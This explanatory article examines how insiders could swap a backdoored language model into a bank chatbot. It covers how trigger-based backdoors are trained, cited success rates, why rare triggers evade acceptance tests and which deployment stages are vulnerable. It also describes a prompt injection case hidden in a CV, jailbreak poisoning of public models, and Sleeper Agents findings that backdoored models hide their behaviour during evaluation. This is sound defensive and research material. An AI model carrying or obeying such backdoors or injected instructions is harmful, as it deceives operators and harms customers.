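# Backdoored language models swapped into chatbots by insiders

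## A chatbot's response module and what a model swap is

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. In many chatbots, the replies are written by a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text that produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before an organisation offers a chatbot to customers, it normally tests a specific version of a model and clears it for use. That version is the *approved model*. In a *model swap*, somebody replaces the approved model with another one while everything around it appears unchanged.

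A swap can be an accident, as when an engineer loads the wrong version. The dangerous case is a replacement that contains a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that someone deliberately placed in the model and that stays inactive until a chosen condition appears. Such a model can come from an outside supplier or from an *insider*, a person such as an employee, contractor or executive who misuses legitimate access. An insider can act after the organisation has finished its tests.

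### The path of one message

*Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants*, a 2020 survey by Ye and Li, divides a chatbot into four modules. The client module is the part the user interacts with, such as an app, a website or a smart speaker, along with any applications the chatbot can control. The communication module carries messages between the other modules. The response generation module, or *response module* for short, interprets a message and produces the reply. The database module stores the message history, the user's preferences and other data relevant to the conversation.

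Suppose a customer logs in to her bank's app and asks why a shop charged her twice. The client module verifies her identity. The communication module encrypts her question, sends it to the bank's server and monitors the traffic for signs of an attack. The response module on the server then handles the question. In the systems Ye and Li examined, this module either parsed the text into useful fields or used a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers. It then either composed an answer or picked the best one from a repository of candidates, sometimes after consulting the database. The communication module sends the reply to the customer's phone, and the database module records the exchange.

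The scheme has held up reasonably well. *Chatbots to ChatGPT in a Cybersecurity Space* (Qammar, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a survey that runs up to GPT-4, uses the same four modules and changes little except the name of the communication module, which it calls the "network" module.

A customer often can't tell which module an attacker has reached. Ye and Li mention a banking chatbot that rejects a credit application because someone has altered the credit scores in its database. A backdoored response module could reject the same application even if every score were correct, and an investigator who checked only the database would find nothing wrong.

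### What fills the response module today

A large language model now does both the interpreting and the composing. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into weights, the large tables of numbers that form its core, and the code that turns those numbers into output. In practice, the weights come with several smaller files. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number, since the network computes only with numbers. The *chat template* is a small program that turns a conversation between alternating speakers into the single stretch of text the model reads. Configuration files record the model's dimensions and settings. There may also be adapters, small additional sets of weights that adjust a model for a particular job without changing the main weights. The weights and these files together make up the *model package*.

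The package does nothing until serving software loads it into memory and feeds it messages. The organisation also writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the software places ahead of each conversation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, gives the example of a prompt that tells the model it is a helpful financial assistant. Its diagram of a typical business installation shows a layer of software, called an orchestration library, that connects the model to outside data such as documents and databases, and to applications that send requests to other programs, write emails or do calculations. These connections are the chatbot's tools.

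To answer the question about the double charge, the response module's software gathers the system prompt, the conversation so far and perhaps the bank's page on disputed payments. The template joins them into one text, the tokenizer converts that text into numbers, and the model uses its weights to generate a reply token by token. If the output contains a request to look up the customer's transactions, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that some applications build commands from a model's output and execute them without human supervision. Someone who controls the model in such a system therefore also has some control over the tools.

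A model swap here means replacing any part of the model package, which includes the chat template as well as the weights. The template runs at every call, between the user's text and the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports laboratory attacks on eighteen models that changed only the template. The altered template inserted hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The system prompt is not part of the package, because the organisation writes it and can change it at will. An insider who rewrites the system prompt has tampered with the chatbot, perhaps badly, but the approved model is still running.

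### The bank, model A and model B

The condition that activates a backdoor is its *trigger*, which can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a pattern of conversation. The model's response to the trigger is the *triggered behaviour*. Vassilev and colleagues also use the older word "trojan", and their definition requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation, since otherwise the odd behaviour would show up in everyday use and make people suspicious. In a bank's chatbot, the word "mortgage" would be useless as a trigger because customers would use it often. A rare trigger also makes the backdoor harder for testers to find, because their questions tend to resemble the ones customers ask. The Hacker News (2026), in its coverage of the Microsoft research, calls backdoored models "sleeper agents".

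Suppose a bank wants a chatbot for customer service and picks model A as a candidate. Its staff check where model A came from, ask it a long list of questions, try to provoke it into giving bad advice or revealing account details, and then approve it. Some months after model A goes into service, an insider replaces it with model B.

Model B is a copy of A with a backdoor added, which a person with the right skills can do by training the copy further. Starting from a copy helps the insider because B has the same size and file names as A, runs at the same speed and writes in the same manner. On nearly every customer message, B gives a reply that A might have given. The two models behave differently only when the trigger appears. The app, the login, the database and the system prompt are unchanged. The insider could swap the models at several points between the bank's storage and the running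 server, and need not be the person who trained B.

The bank has lost *integrity*, the assurance that nobody has changed the model without authorisation. *AI Integrity*, a threat assessment by the policy institute IAPS, lists integrity as one of the three traditional aims of information security. Confidentiality keeps sensitive information secret, integrity keeps data authentic and uncorrupted, and availability keeps systems running when people need them. An organisation can lose one and keep the other two, as the bank does if the insider swaps the model without leaking account numbers or interrupting the service. IAPS judges that backdoors with trigger phrases are already technically feasible, and it names insiders, states and terrorist groups among those who might attack integrity. The summary gives no case of an insider caught replacing a model.

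Some security writing uses "integrity" more broadly. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as any attack that forces a system to work against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker, even if the attack leaves the model untouched. The narrower sense, which concerns changes to the model itself, is the useful one for discussing a swap.

*Provenance* is the record of where a model came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Model A's record includes its publisher, download date, test results and the name of the manager who approved it. Model B has no record of its own, and anyone at the bank who checks which model the chatbot runs will find Model A's record.

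### Prompt injection and malware in model files

People easily confuse a swap with two other attacks on chatbots, and the defences differ.

*Prompt injection* is hostile text sent to an unaltered model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score candidates' CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. This can work because a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Database programmers solved a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, by forcing the database to treat a user's input only as data. David C doubts that anyone will find an equally complete fix for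 language models, and advises designers to limit what an attacker could achieve through the model.

If somebody attacks the bank's chatbot in this way, the chatbot still runs model A, which the bank approved. The attacker has to get hostile text in front of the model and exploits a weakness that language models share. After a swap, the fault is in one particular model, and the bank can remove it by restoring A if it discovers the swap. Limits on the chatbot's tools reduce the damage in both cases.

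An injection and a backdoor trigger can look alike from outside, since both arrive as text. An investigator with a clean copy of A could try the same text on both models. An injection that worked on the live chatbot has a fair chance of working on the clean copy too, whereas a trigger for B's backdoor should do nothing there. A single try isn't conclusive, because a model's replies vary from run to run.

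Malware in a model file is hostile code that runs when a computer loads the file. Much of the risk comes from pickle, a file format that the popular PyTorch software uses by default for weights. Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of models, explains in its documentation page *Pickle Scanning* that a pickle file is essentially a stack of instructions. The computer executes them in order as it rebuilds the data, and an attacker can add instructions that run any code. heise online's news report *Hugging Face* describes manipulated models in that repository that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can send commands to the infected machine. The security firm ReversingLabs analysed the case under the name nullifAI.

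Malware of this kind attacks the computer without needing a conversation, whereas a backdoor in the weights acts through what the model writes. The standard remedy for such malware is a newer file format, safetensors, which Hugging Face's *Model safety* presents. It contains only data, so it leaves no place for code that runs on loading. It doesn't keep out a backdoor in the weights, because that backdoor is also data. Model B, saved as safetensors, is a well-formed file of numbers that differ somewhat from A's, and it contains nothing an antivirus program could recognise. Vassilev and colleagues accept that conventional scanning of model files helps with some risks, and call for new methods to detect poisoned models.

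A malicious chat template falls between these categories. It is code, like malware, but it does harm by changing the model's input and therefore its answers. Because the template is part of the model package, replacing it counts as a swap.

### Where verifying the publisher falls short

Ye and Li discuss backdoored models under language model attacks. They write that chatbot developers had come to depend on pretrained language models, and that an attacker could exploit this with a model built to malfunction in very specific ways. In their account, the malicious model gets in during development if the programmer does not take the time to vet each model. It has no perceivable effect on normal messages, but certain triggers make the chatbot misbehave, for instance by replying with offensive language. Ye and Li cite one research paper for the attack and no recorded incident.

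Ye and Li say the simplest remedy is good practice, meaning that developers should verify that a legitimate organisation distributed a language model before building it into a chatbot, and should verify future updates as well. They also sketch a more ambitious remedy, in which an algorithm searches for trigger words and the developers then either retrain the chatbot to remove the triggers or discard the model. Three years later, Qammar and colleagues again listed verification of the model and its updates as the countermeasure, but their entry describes the attack only as an attempt to steal information and does not mention the trigger.

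This is sensible advice against a bad model from a stranger, but even there it provides limited assurance. Hugging Face notes that a cryptographic signature on an upload to its repository guarantees the file's origin but not its safety. A reputable publisher can unknowingly pass on a backdoored model.

An insider creates a different problem, which Ye and Li do not discuss. The bank's staff correctly verified the publisher of model A, but the insider then replaced it with model B, which never went through that check. The insider did not have to impersonate a publisher or persuade a developer to download anything, because B was made from the bank's own approved model. The insider has what Vassilev and colleagues call "model control", the ability to alter a model's parameters. Their examples are public fine-tuning services and openly available weights, but an employee with permission to write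 to the bank's model storage can replace the model directly.

The second half of the advice, which has the bank verify model updates, can catch a swap only if somebody notices that the model has changed. When a publisher releases a new version, the release prompts the check, but an insider can swap the model without announcing it. An insider with enough authority can also log the change as routine maintenance and sign off the verification personally. For the advice to work against such a person, the bank would have to keep comparing the running model with the one it approved, using signatures or some other means, and do so where the insider can't interfere with it.

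## How a backdoor is trained into a language model

Model B has to answer ordinary messages as model A would, and produce the triggered behaviour when a message contains the trigger. It learns to do both by training on examples, which is also how language models gain their other abilities.

For a chatbot, a training example is a conversation so far and the reply that should follow. The training program feeds the conversation to the model and calculates a number called the *loss*, which is high if the model gives that reply a low probability. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. After enough repetitions, the model writes replies like the ones in its examples, even if somebody chose those examples in bad faith.

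### Two aims in one loss

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, wrote both aims as a single formula for models that generate text. They set it up as a quantity to maximise. With the sign reversed, it becomes a loss to minimise:

L(θ) = λ · C(θ) + (1 − λ) · T(θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights, and L(θ) is the total loss that those weights produce.

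C(θ) is the loss on clean examples, each of which pairs an ordinary conversation x with its normal reply y. It is the sum of −log p(y | x) over all these pairs, where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x.

T(θ) is the loss on triggered examples, which are pairs (x′, y′) where x′ is a conversation containing the trigger and y′ is the reply the attacker wants. It is the sum of −log p(y′ | x′) over all these pairs.

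Finally, λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily the clean examples count against the triggered ones.

The negative logarithm turns a probability into a penalty. The penalty is 0 for a reply to which the model gives probability 1, about 0.69 for a reply with probability 0.5, and about 4.6 for one with probability 0.01. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum over tokens.

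Suppose the trigger for the bank's model B is some rare phrase, and the triggered behaviour is to tell the customer that a disputed charge is valid. The clean pairs match questions about charges with the answers A would give. The triggered pairs match similar questions, with the phrase added, to answers saying that the charge is valid. With λ at 1, the triggered pairs have no weight in the loss, and B stays a copy of A, with no backdoor. With λ at 0, the clean pairs have no weight, and B may start telling every customer that every charge is valid. Between those extremes, B is trained to give different answers to questions that differ only in the phrase. Both terms of the loss can be small only if B learns the backdoor, which means that its answers depend on whether the phrase is present.

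All of this concerns backdoors in the weights. A backdoor in the chat template needs no training at all.

### Measuring whether it worked

The *attack success rate* measures the second aim. It is the fraction of triggered inputs that produce the triggered behaviour. Performance on clean input measures the first, and researchers usually compare it with the performance of a model trained without the backdoor.

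*BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) gives a strict version of the clean measure for models that sort text into categories. It is the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoored model and a clean reference model choose the same category. A chatbot has no single correct reply to match, so studies of chatbots use indirect measures. A common one is *perplexity*, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token in normal text. A perplexity of 4 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. If perplexity barely changes after the backdoor is added, the model has probably kept its general skill, although its answers may still differ.

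Some studies also report a false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger that set off the behaviour anyway. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs this rate close to zero.

### The first experiments, on classifiers

Early backdoor research on language models mostly targeted models that label text. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covers attacks on BERT, XLNet and GPT-2, pretrained models that developers at the time adapted to particular tasks. In the paper's scenario, an attacker alters the weights of such a model and offers it to others, but leaves the architecture unchanged because a user could detect a change by checking the specification. The victim then adds a classifier on top and may train the whole system further.

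One task Zhang and colleagues tested was spotting abusive comments in a public set of about 223,500 from Wikipedia. The backdoor was meant to make the system pass abuse as harmless, or flag harmless comments as abuse, whenever the trigger appeared. Across 800 triggered comments, the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time in every setting they tried. On clean comments, the backdoored systems scored between 0.979 and 0.983 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against about 0.984 for systems built on models without the backdoor. By default, they gave the triggered examples four times the weight of the clean ones. In the formula above, this corresponds to λ = 0.2 if each term is an average instead of a sum.

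Researchers also built triggers from two words that had to appear together. When they trained models only on triggered examples with both words, one word alone often set off the behaviour, and XLNet classified only 20 to 36% of the one-word comments correctly. Adding examples that contained one of the words and carried the normal label raised this figure to 98% or more. Clean examples therefore teach the model which inputs should not set off the backdoor, as well as how to behave in general. As a result, a tester who happens to type only one of the two words may see nothing odd.

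*BadNL* compared altered characters, single words and whole sentences as triggers. Some of the characters are invisible to a person reading the message on a screen. The attacker poisons the training data, but someone else may do the training. On a set of film reviews with five grades from strongly negative to strongly positive, one of the character triggers succeeded 98.9% of the time with 3% of the training data poisoned. Performance on clean reviews rose by 1.5%, which is presumably noise. In the 2021 workshop version of *BadNL*, word triggers succeeded every time on three sets of reviews, and performance on clean reviews fell by 0.18%, 1.26% and 0.19%.

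These impressive numbers are for classifiers, which are easier to backdoor than chatbots. The attacker only has to make a classifier output one of a few labels, whereas a backdoored chatbot has to write something that fits the conversation.

### Poisoned conversations

Sun and colleagues built a set of triggered conversations from film subtitles. They looked for lines that had several responses in the subtitles, some clean and some containing racist or sexist words. They paired each line with a clean response, and the same line plus the trigger with an offensive one. The y′ in their formula is therefore a different sentence each time, so the model has to learn a style of reply rather than a fixed response.

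*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker with much less control, a malicious user of a chatbot whose owners periodically retrain it on recent conversations with users. Microsoft's Tay learned in this way, and the company withdrew it in 2016 after Twitter users taught it abusive language. Tay's attackers made it abusive in general, without a trigger. Weeks and colleagues asked whether a malicious user could also plant a backdoor through the conversations used for retraining.

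Such a user writes only one side of the conversation. In the experiment, the attacker sent a harmless message containing the trigger word, let the chatbot answer, and then sent something abusive. Retraining treats each user message as an example of a good reply to the preceding turns, so the next version of the chatbot could learn to produce abuse after the trigger.

One target was a chatbot made from BART, a model with 140 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The other was a compact version of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot, with about 400 million. Other chatbots simulated the honest users, because recruiting people to talk to a machine that might abuse them would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The simulation produced 24,000 conversations for each target. The table gives the share of triggered messages that got an abusive reply after retraining, averaged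 over five trials.

| Conversations poisoned | BART chatbot, varied abuse | BlenderBot, varied abuse | BlenderBot, repetitive abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.34% | 7.44% |
| 10% | 74.82% | 6.48% | 70.58% |
| 30% | 89.62% | 2.18% | 99.50% |

The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the program that counted abusive replies missed about a third of the abuse in its own tests. Even so, planting a backdoor in a chatbot was clearly harder than planting one in a classifier, for which Weeks and colleagues cite success above 99% with 10% of the data poisoned. BlenderBot resisted varied abuse almost completely. Weeks and colleagues suspect this is because it was originally trained on carefully chosen conversations that stressed traits such as empathy. BlenderBot did learn repetitive abuse, but the chatbot's owner can spot that more easily in the data.

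The chatbot's owner can defend against this by filtering out abusive examples before retraining. One such filter cut the BART chatbot's rate from 89.62% to 0.02%, but the rate rose to 46.56% when the attacker reworded the abuse to evade such filters.

### Triggers spread over several turns

A chatbot's model reads the earlier turns of a conversation along with the latest message, so an attacker can spread a backdoor's trigger over several turns. *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models* (Chen, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that used interjections and punctuation marks common in chat as triggers. The trigger appeared in one message in the single-turn attack, but in each of the user's messages in the multi-turn attack, where the model gave the planted reply, an invitation to visit a web address, at the end.

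The model was trained on 13,118 everyday English dialogues, 2% of them poisoned. The training loss adds the clean and triggered terms without a weighting factor λ, so the balance between them depends on the number of poisoned conversations, each of which adds a term to the triggered side.

When the triggers were interjections, DialoGPT, a chatbot model with 347 million parameters, gave the planted reply in 97.4% of test conversations after the single-turn attack and 99.5% after the multi-turn attack. With punctuation marks as triggers, the rates were 83.0% and 99.0%. The rate for the least effective mark rose from 57.5% to 99.8% when it appeared throughout the conversation. Average perplexity stayed between 4.06 and 4.12, compared with 4.07 for the clean model. The attack also worked on small versions of GPT-Neo, OPT and LLaMa, with 125 to 350 million parameters.

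Chen, Ivanov and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any reply in a test conversation contained the planted sentence. This inflates these figures a little, because the model had several chances to produce it. They acknowledge that they tested only small models and used a single collection of dialogues, and that these differ considerably from commercial services.

Interjections are also common in real chats, and users would soon complain about a backdoor that fires whenever someone types a laugh. Spreading the trigger over many turns may avoid this, since the full pattern can be rare even if each part is common. System prompts can also interfere with a backdoor. When the same researchers tried an older attack on a chatbot with a system prompt, it often missed triggered messages and fired on clean ones. Another method, which had worked well in machine translation, never succeeded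 in their dialogue tests.

### What further training leaves in place

A company that takes a model from a supplier often trains it further on its own data, and might hope that this removes any backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 and found that the attack success rate dropped by at most about four percentage points when the victim retrained the whole comment-detection system. They suggest this is because the trigger is rare in the victim's data. Ordinary further training uses only clean examples, and none of them correct what the model does when the trigger appears, so a backdoor tends to fade only as a side effect of other changes.

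The best-known study of backdoors in large language models is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to pursue a harmful aim. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove the hidden behaviour.

The backdoor could persist through all the kinds of training the survey lists. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts it towards answers that people rate highly. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. The survey reports that in some cases adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better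 and looked safe in evaluation.

That result, which concerns backdoors that researchers planted on purpose, means that passing tests after safety training is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone. It doesn't rule out that some training could remove one. In a model swap, whether the backdoor can survive training hardly matters at first, because an insider can install model B after the bank has finished all its training. It becomes important if the bank later tries to clean B instead of replacing it.

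### How much poisoned data it takes

The studies above measure poison as a percentage of the training data. Large language models learn from so many documents that even 1% would be a lot of text to plant. In a collection of ten million documents, 1% would be 100,000.

Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their percentage of the training data. According to IAPS, about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In a collection of ten million documents, that is 0.0025%. IAPS also cites work by Bowen and colleagues on 24 frontier models, in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did.

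IAPS takes the 250-document finding to suggest that a small number of samples could poison a model of any size, but the experiment only tested models up to 13 billion parameters. The number may well stay constant for larger models, but someone would have to test that. It also can't be assumed to apply to every backdoor, because a more complicated behaviour could need more examples, and later training by the developer could weaken the backdoor. The experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could get the documents into the training data, because it started with them already there.

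Outsiders have probably trained a backdoor into a language model at least once by poisoning its training data, without an insider or a model swap. IAPS describes a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that went into the training of DeepSeek R1. The text reportedly let users bypass the model's safety restrictions.

Two more recent lines of research suggest that inspecting training data has limits as a way to find backdoors. Work from 2025 on *inductive backdoors* showed that a model can acquire a trigger and a behaviour that never appear together in its training examples, by generalising from examples that each look harmless. *Phantom Transfer*, a poisoning attack from 2026, works through text that reads as ordinary, and filtering or rewording that text did not reliably remove the effect. Both are laboratory results, but they suggest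 that a reviewer who looks for the trigger word next to the bad reply may find nothing, even in data that plants a backdoor.

### Why acceptance tests miss the trigger

If the bank reran all its acceptance tests on the live model, Model B would probably pass.

Let p be the fraction of test prompts that contain the trigger, and n the number of prompts the testers try. A single prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent of one another, all of them miss it with probability

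(1 − p)ⁿ

A test of 100,000 prompts (n = 100,000) would be generous for a customer service chatbot. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger (p = 0.000001), that test has about a 90% chance of missing it. With a million prompts, the chance is still about 37%. The bank would need roughly three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

If two ordinary words each appear in one test prompt in a thousand, and they appear independently, both will appear together in about one prompt in a million. Zhang and colleagues trained models on this kind of two-word trigger. IAPS describes a similar idea in a fictional scenario in which spies plant a backdoor that needs two conditions at once. They choose one of the conditions, such as the name of a particular company, because a developer's tests are unlikely to contain it.

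The formula can overstate the testers' chance of finding the backdoor. It counts a test as successful if the prompt contains the trigger, but the backdoor might not fire that time, or the tester might not recognise the result as wrong. For example, an answer telling a customer that a charge is valid looks normal. Test prompts are also rarely independent. Staff tend to write them from templates, and a thousand variations on the same question about overdrafts add little to the chance of hitting an unrelated phrase. If every test consists of one message, a trigger that needs several turns has p = 0, so no number of tests will find it.

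An attacker can also make p far smaller than one in a million by using eight random lower-case letters as the trigger. There are about 209 billion such strings, so nobody is likely to type the right one by accident. Testers may find the backdoor more often than the formula predicts if it also responds to strings similar to the trigger, a weakness that some backdoor scanners exploit.

Customers will send the chatbot far more messages than the bank uses to test it beforehand. If it receives 50,000 messages a day and customers happen to use the trigger in one message per million, the backdoor will activate about once every 20 days. Whether the bank notices depends on customers complaining and on someone comparing the complaints. An attacker who plans to wait a year therefore has reason to choose a rarer trigger.

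### What changes when the attacker trains the model

An outside poisoner can't be sure an attack will work. The developer may never collect the planted documents, or may filter them out. Honest data may outweigh them, and later training may weaken their effect. Success can also depend heavily on the target. Weeks and colleagues found that the same varied abuse worked on one chatbot in about 90% of cases and on another in 2%. The poisoner may not find out whether the attack worked until the model is deployed.

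An insider who trains model B does not have this problem. He writes or selects every example, decides how many contain the trigger, and sets the balance between the clean and triggered terms. His examples don't pass through a filter unless he adds one. He can also measure the attack success rate and the clean performance before anyone else sees the model, and if B does poorly, he can discard it and train another. The 250-document result, which is alarming for developers who gather data from the internet, hardly matters to him because he can use as many poisoned examples as he likes.

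Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the one described here that comes closest to the position of the bank's insider, because their attacker trains the model directly. But that attacker had to prepare for a victim who would add a classifier of unknown design and perhaps retrain everything, while the insider knows or can find out the system prompt, the tools and the kinds of questions customers ask. He still needs a copy of model A's weights, computing power and enough skill to keep model B's ordinary answers close to A's. He may hire or persuade somebody else to supply the last two. Model B reaches customers only if somebody then gets it into the bank's systems in place of A.

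## Where an insider can replace the approved model

After the bank approves model A, the model passes through several systems before it answers a customer, and different employees run each system. A registry lists the model, engineers convert it for the bank's hardware, and a storage system keeps the files. A configuration file specifies which model the serving software loads, and a router sends customers' messages to that model. Companies arrange these steps differently, and small ones skip some.

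An insider has to succeed at only one of these points, and mostly needs the skills of an ordinary system administrator. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in devices that connect to the brain, treats attacks on model registries and serving systems as identical to attacks on cloud applications in general.

### Registry and conversion

The registry is a catalogue of the bank's models. Each entry gives a version number, test results and the location of the model's files. Data scientists usually create the entries, and a manager or release engineer marks one as approved. Many registries also let staff attach a movable label, such as "production", to a version. If someone moves the label from A to B, or edits A's entry so that it points to B's files, every system that requests the approved model will get B. If the bank keeps a change log that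 the insider can't edit, the log should show which account made the change and when. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a compromised registry as one route to what it calls live model poisoning, along with the system that delivers model updates and the environment in which the model runs.

Engineers then often convert the model to the format their serving software needs and compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The engineers who run the conversion, and sometimes a contractor, have access to the model at this stage.

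A substitution during conversion is hard to spot because conversion changes the file anyway. Even an honest conversion of A has a different *hash* from the approved original (a hash is a short value computed from a file, which in practice changes if any bit of the file changes). The bank may also have run its acceptance tests only on the original. A good log of the conversion records the input file, the settings and the output, so that an investigator can repeat the job and compare the results, although some tools don't produce exactly the same file twice. Such a log may not exist. Google Cloud observes that AI training often consists of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, and a conversion that an engineer ran by hand could easily go unrecorded too.

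Attackers can also tamper with a model after conversion. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on models that run on phones and similar devices, describes DeepPayload, a research attack that adds a backdoor to a model that its developers have already compiled and deployed. Many older methods needed the training data or retraining. The attack shows that compiling a model does not by itself protect it, though a large language model on a bank's servers is a different target from a model in a phone app.

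### Storage and configuration

The converted files go into storage, usually with copies in several places. Cloud administrators, some machine-learning engineers and the automated accounts that deliver new versions can normally write to it. An insider who overwrites the approved model's file with a backdoored one under the same name leaves the registry untouched, so anyone who looks there will still see the approved model and its full history. The storage system can log which account wrote the file and when, and the new file will have a different hash, but these only help if someone checks them.

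*Sentry* (2025) proposes a system that authenticates models while they load. It assumes that an internal or external attacker may tamper with a model at any point before it reaches the memory of the GPU, the processor that runs it. The paper lists weak points that include the user's storage, the public hubs that distribute models, and the connections to and from those hubs.

The configuration file specifies which model package, adapters and chat template the serving software uses. Platform engineers edit this file, and developers can often propose changes for a colleague to review. An insider may be able to swap the model by changing a single line. The approved model stays in storage with the correct hash while the chatbot runs the replacement, so a check of the stored file finds nothing wrong. If the bank keeps its configuration under version control, the history shows the old line, the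 new line, the author and the reviewer. Emergency changes are harder to trace because engineers sometimes make them directly on the running system, where version control doesn't record them.

The small files around the weights deserve as much attention as the weights. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports an experiment on 320 mobile apps that used ML Kit, Google's toolkit for adding machine learning to apps. Researchers compromised about 82% of the apps by altering the code that prepares images for the model, without any knowledge of the model itself. In a chatbot, the tokenizer and the chat template similarly prepare text for the model.

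### Memory and routing

When the serving software starts, it copies the model from storage into memory. Server administrators and the people who maintain the software have access at this point. If one of them makes the software load different weights, or alters the weights in memory, the chatbot runs the backdoored model while the registry, stored files and configuration still match the approved one. The likely traces are start-up logs, records of administrators' sessions and changes to the serving software. If the insider changed only the memory, a restart reloads the approved model and erases the altered weights, which are the best evidence.

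The software that runs the model can carry its own backdoor. Google's security guidance for AI describes backdoors in the code that defines a neural network's architecture and warns that they can survive full retraining. Retraining replaces the weights but does not change that code.

The last place is the router, which decides which server answers each message. Network and platform engineers control it. Companies commonly use it to send a small share of customers to a newer version of a model while the rest stay on the older one. An insider could send some customers to a server running B in the same way, while A kept working correctly for everyone else. The router's configuration history and request logs would show the split, and the extra server would probably appear on the bank's computing bill.

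If the bank rents its model from a supplier over the internet, most of these stages take place on the supplier's premises. FINOS's *Tampering with the foundational model*, part of a risk framework for financial firms, says such a supplier faces all the usual insider and supply-chain threats, and counts GPU firmware, the operating system and machine-learning libraries as part of the supply chain. The bank would see only the model's replies and whatever records the supplier chose to share.

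### How IAPS rates the threat from insiders

In IAPS's threat assessment, Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne define a model swap attack as one in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and then replaces the legitimate weights with the poisoned ones. This definition is narrower than the one used for the bank because it excludes swapping the chat template.

IAPS rates insiders as moderately likely to attack the integrity of AI systems. It ranks nation-states first, partly because they have larger budgets and a record of sabotaging other technology, and notes that an intelligence service may recruit an employee. Other insiders may act out of ideology or a personal grievance. Insiders have legitimate access and know where the monitoring has gaps, but they risk prosecution. The law may deter some of them less than it appears to. IAPS says the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies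 when a foreign government is involved, but it knows of no court that has tested whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

"Moderately likely" is a judgement based on motives and access, not a count of incidents. It covers all integrity attacks, including data poisoning, and concerns the developers of the most advanced models. A bank's employees have different opportunities, and they may also be motivated by money, which IAPS's list of insider motives leaves out.

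IAPS pays particular attention to executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that ought to catch them. IAPS cites Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. Those were corporate frauds that did not involve AI models, so they are evidence only that senior people can escape ordinary checks. IAPS is mainly worried that the head of a leading AI company might give a very capable model a secret loyalty to himself.

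At the bank, an executive could order the switch to model B as an urgent update, and the records would show a valid approval. But most executives couldn't do the technical work themselves, and the engineer who did it for them could later become a witness. Junior engineers and researchers have direct access to weights and training systems, and IAPS considers them a risk because their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

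### Swapping a model or poisoning its data

IAPS ranks poisoned training data as the primary route for attacks on integrity. Anyone can try to poison public data without access to the company. IAPS also considers most other methods, such as tampering directly with the weights, easier to detect. Weights set to zero are visible, and adding random noise makes the model's loss jump compared with the snapshots that developers save during training.

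This argument holds for crude sabotage, but it doesn't rule out model B. A copy of A with some further training has no suspicious zeros, and its loss on ordinary text can stay close to A's. IAPS makes an exception for model swaps and says they concern it. In an essay on the same subject, Banerjee explains that an attacker with access to deployment systems could swap the weights even if the company had protected all its training data perfectly. He adds that developers in a hurry may skip even simple checks for tampering.

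| Route | Access needed | Control over the result | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public data | None inside the company | Low, since filters or later training may remove the effect | Documents on the open internet, among a vast number of others |
| Poisoning a company's private training data | The datasets used in the later stages of training | Higher, since the attacker can study the filters | Bad examples in the company's own data, sometimes with the trigger in plain text |
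| Swapping the model | Storage, configuration, servers or another stage after approval | Highest, since the attacker trains and tests the model first | A mismatch with the approved model, plus log entries |

Two of Banerjee's examples show how unpredictable public poisoning is. Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, has published millions of articles designed for the programs that collect text for AI companies. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. Pliny the Liberator, however, apparently gave xAI's Grok 4 a backdoor by accident. The model had learned from posts on X that contained many of his prompts for defeating safety restrictions, and afterwards a prompt with little more than his name could remove those restrictions.

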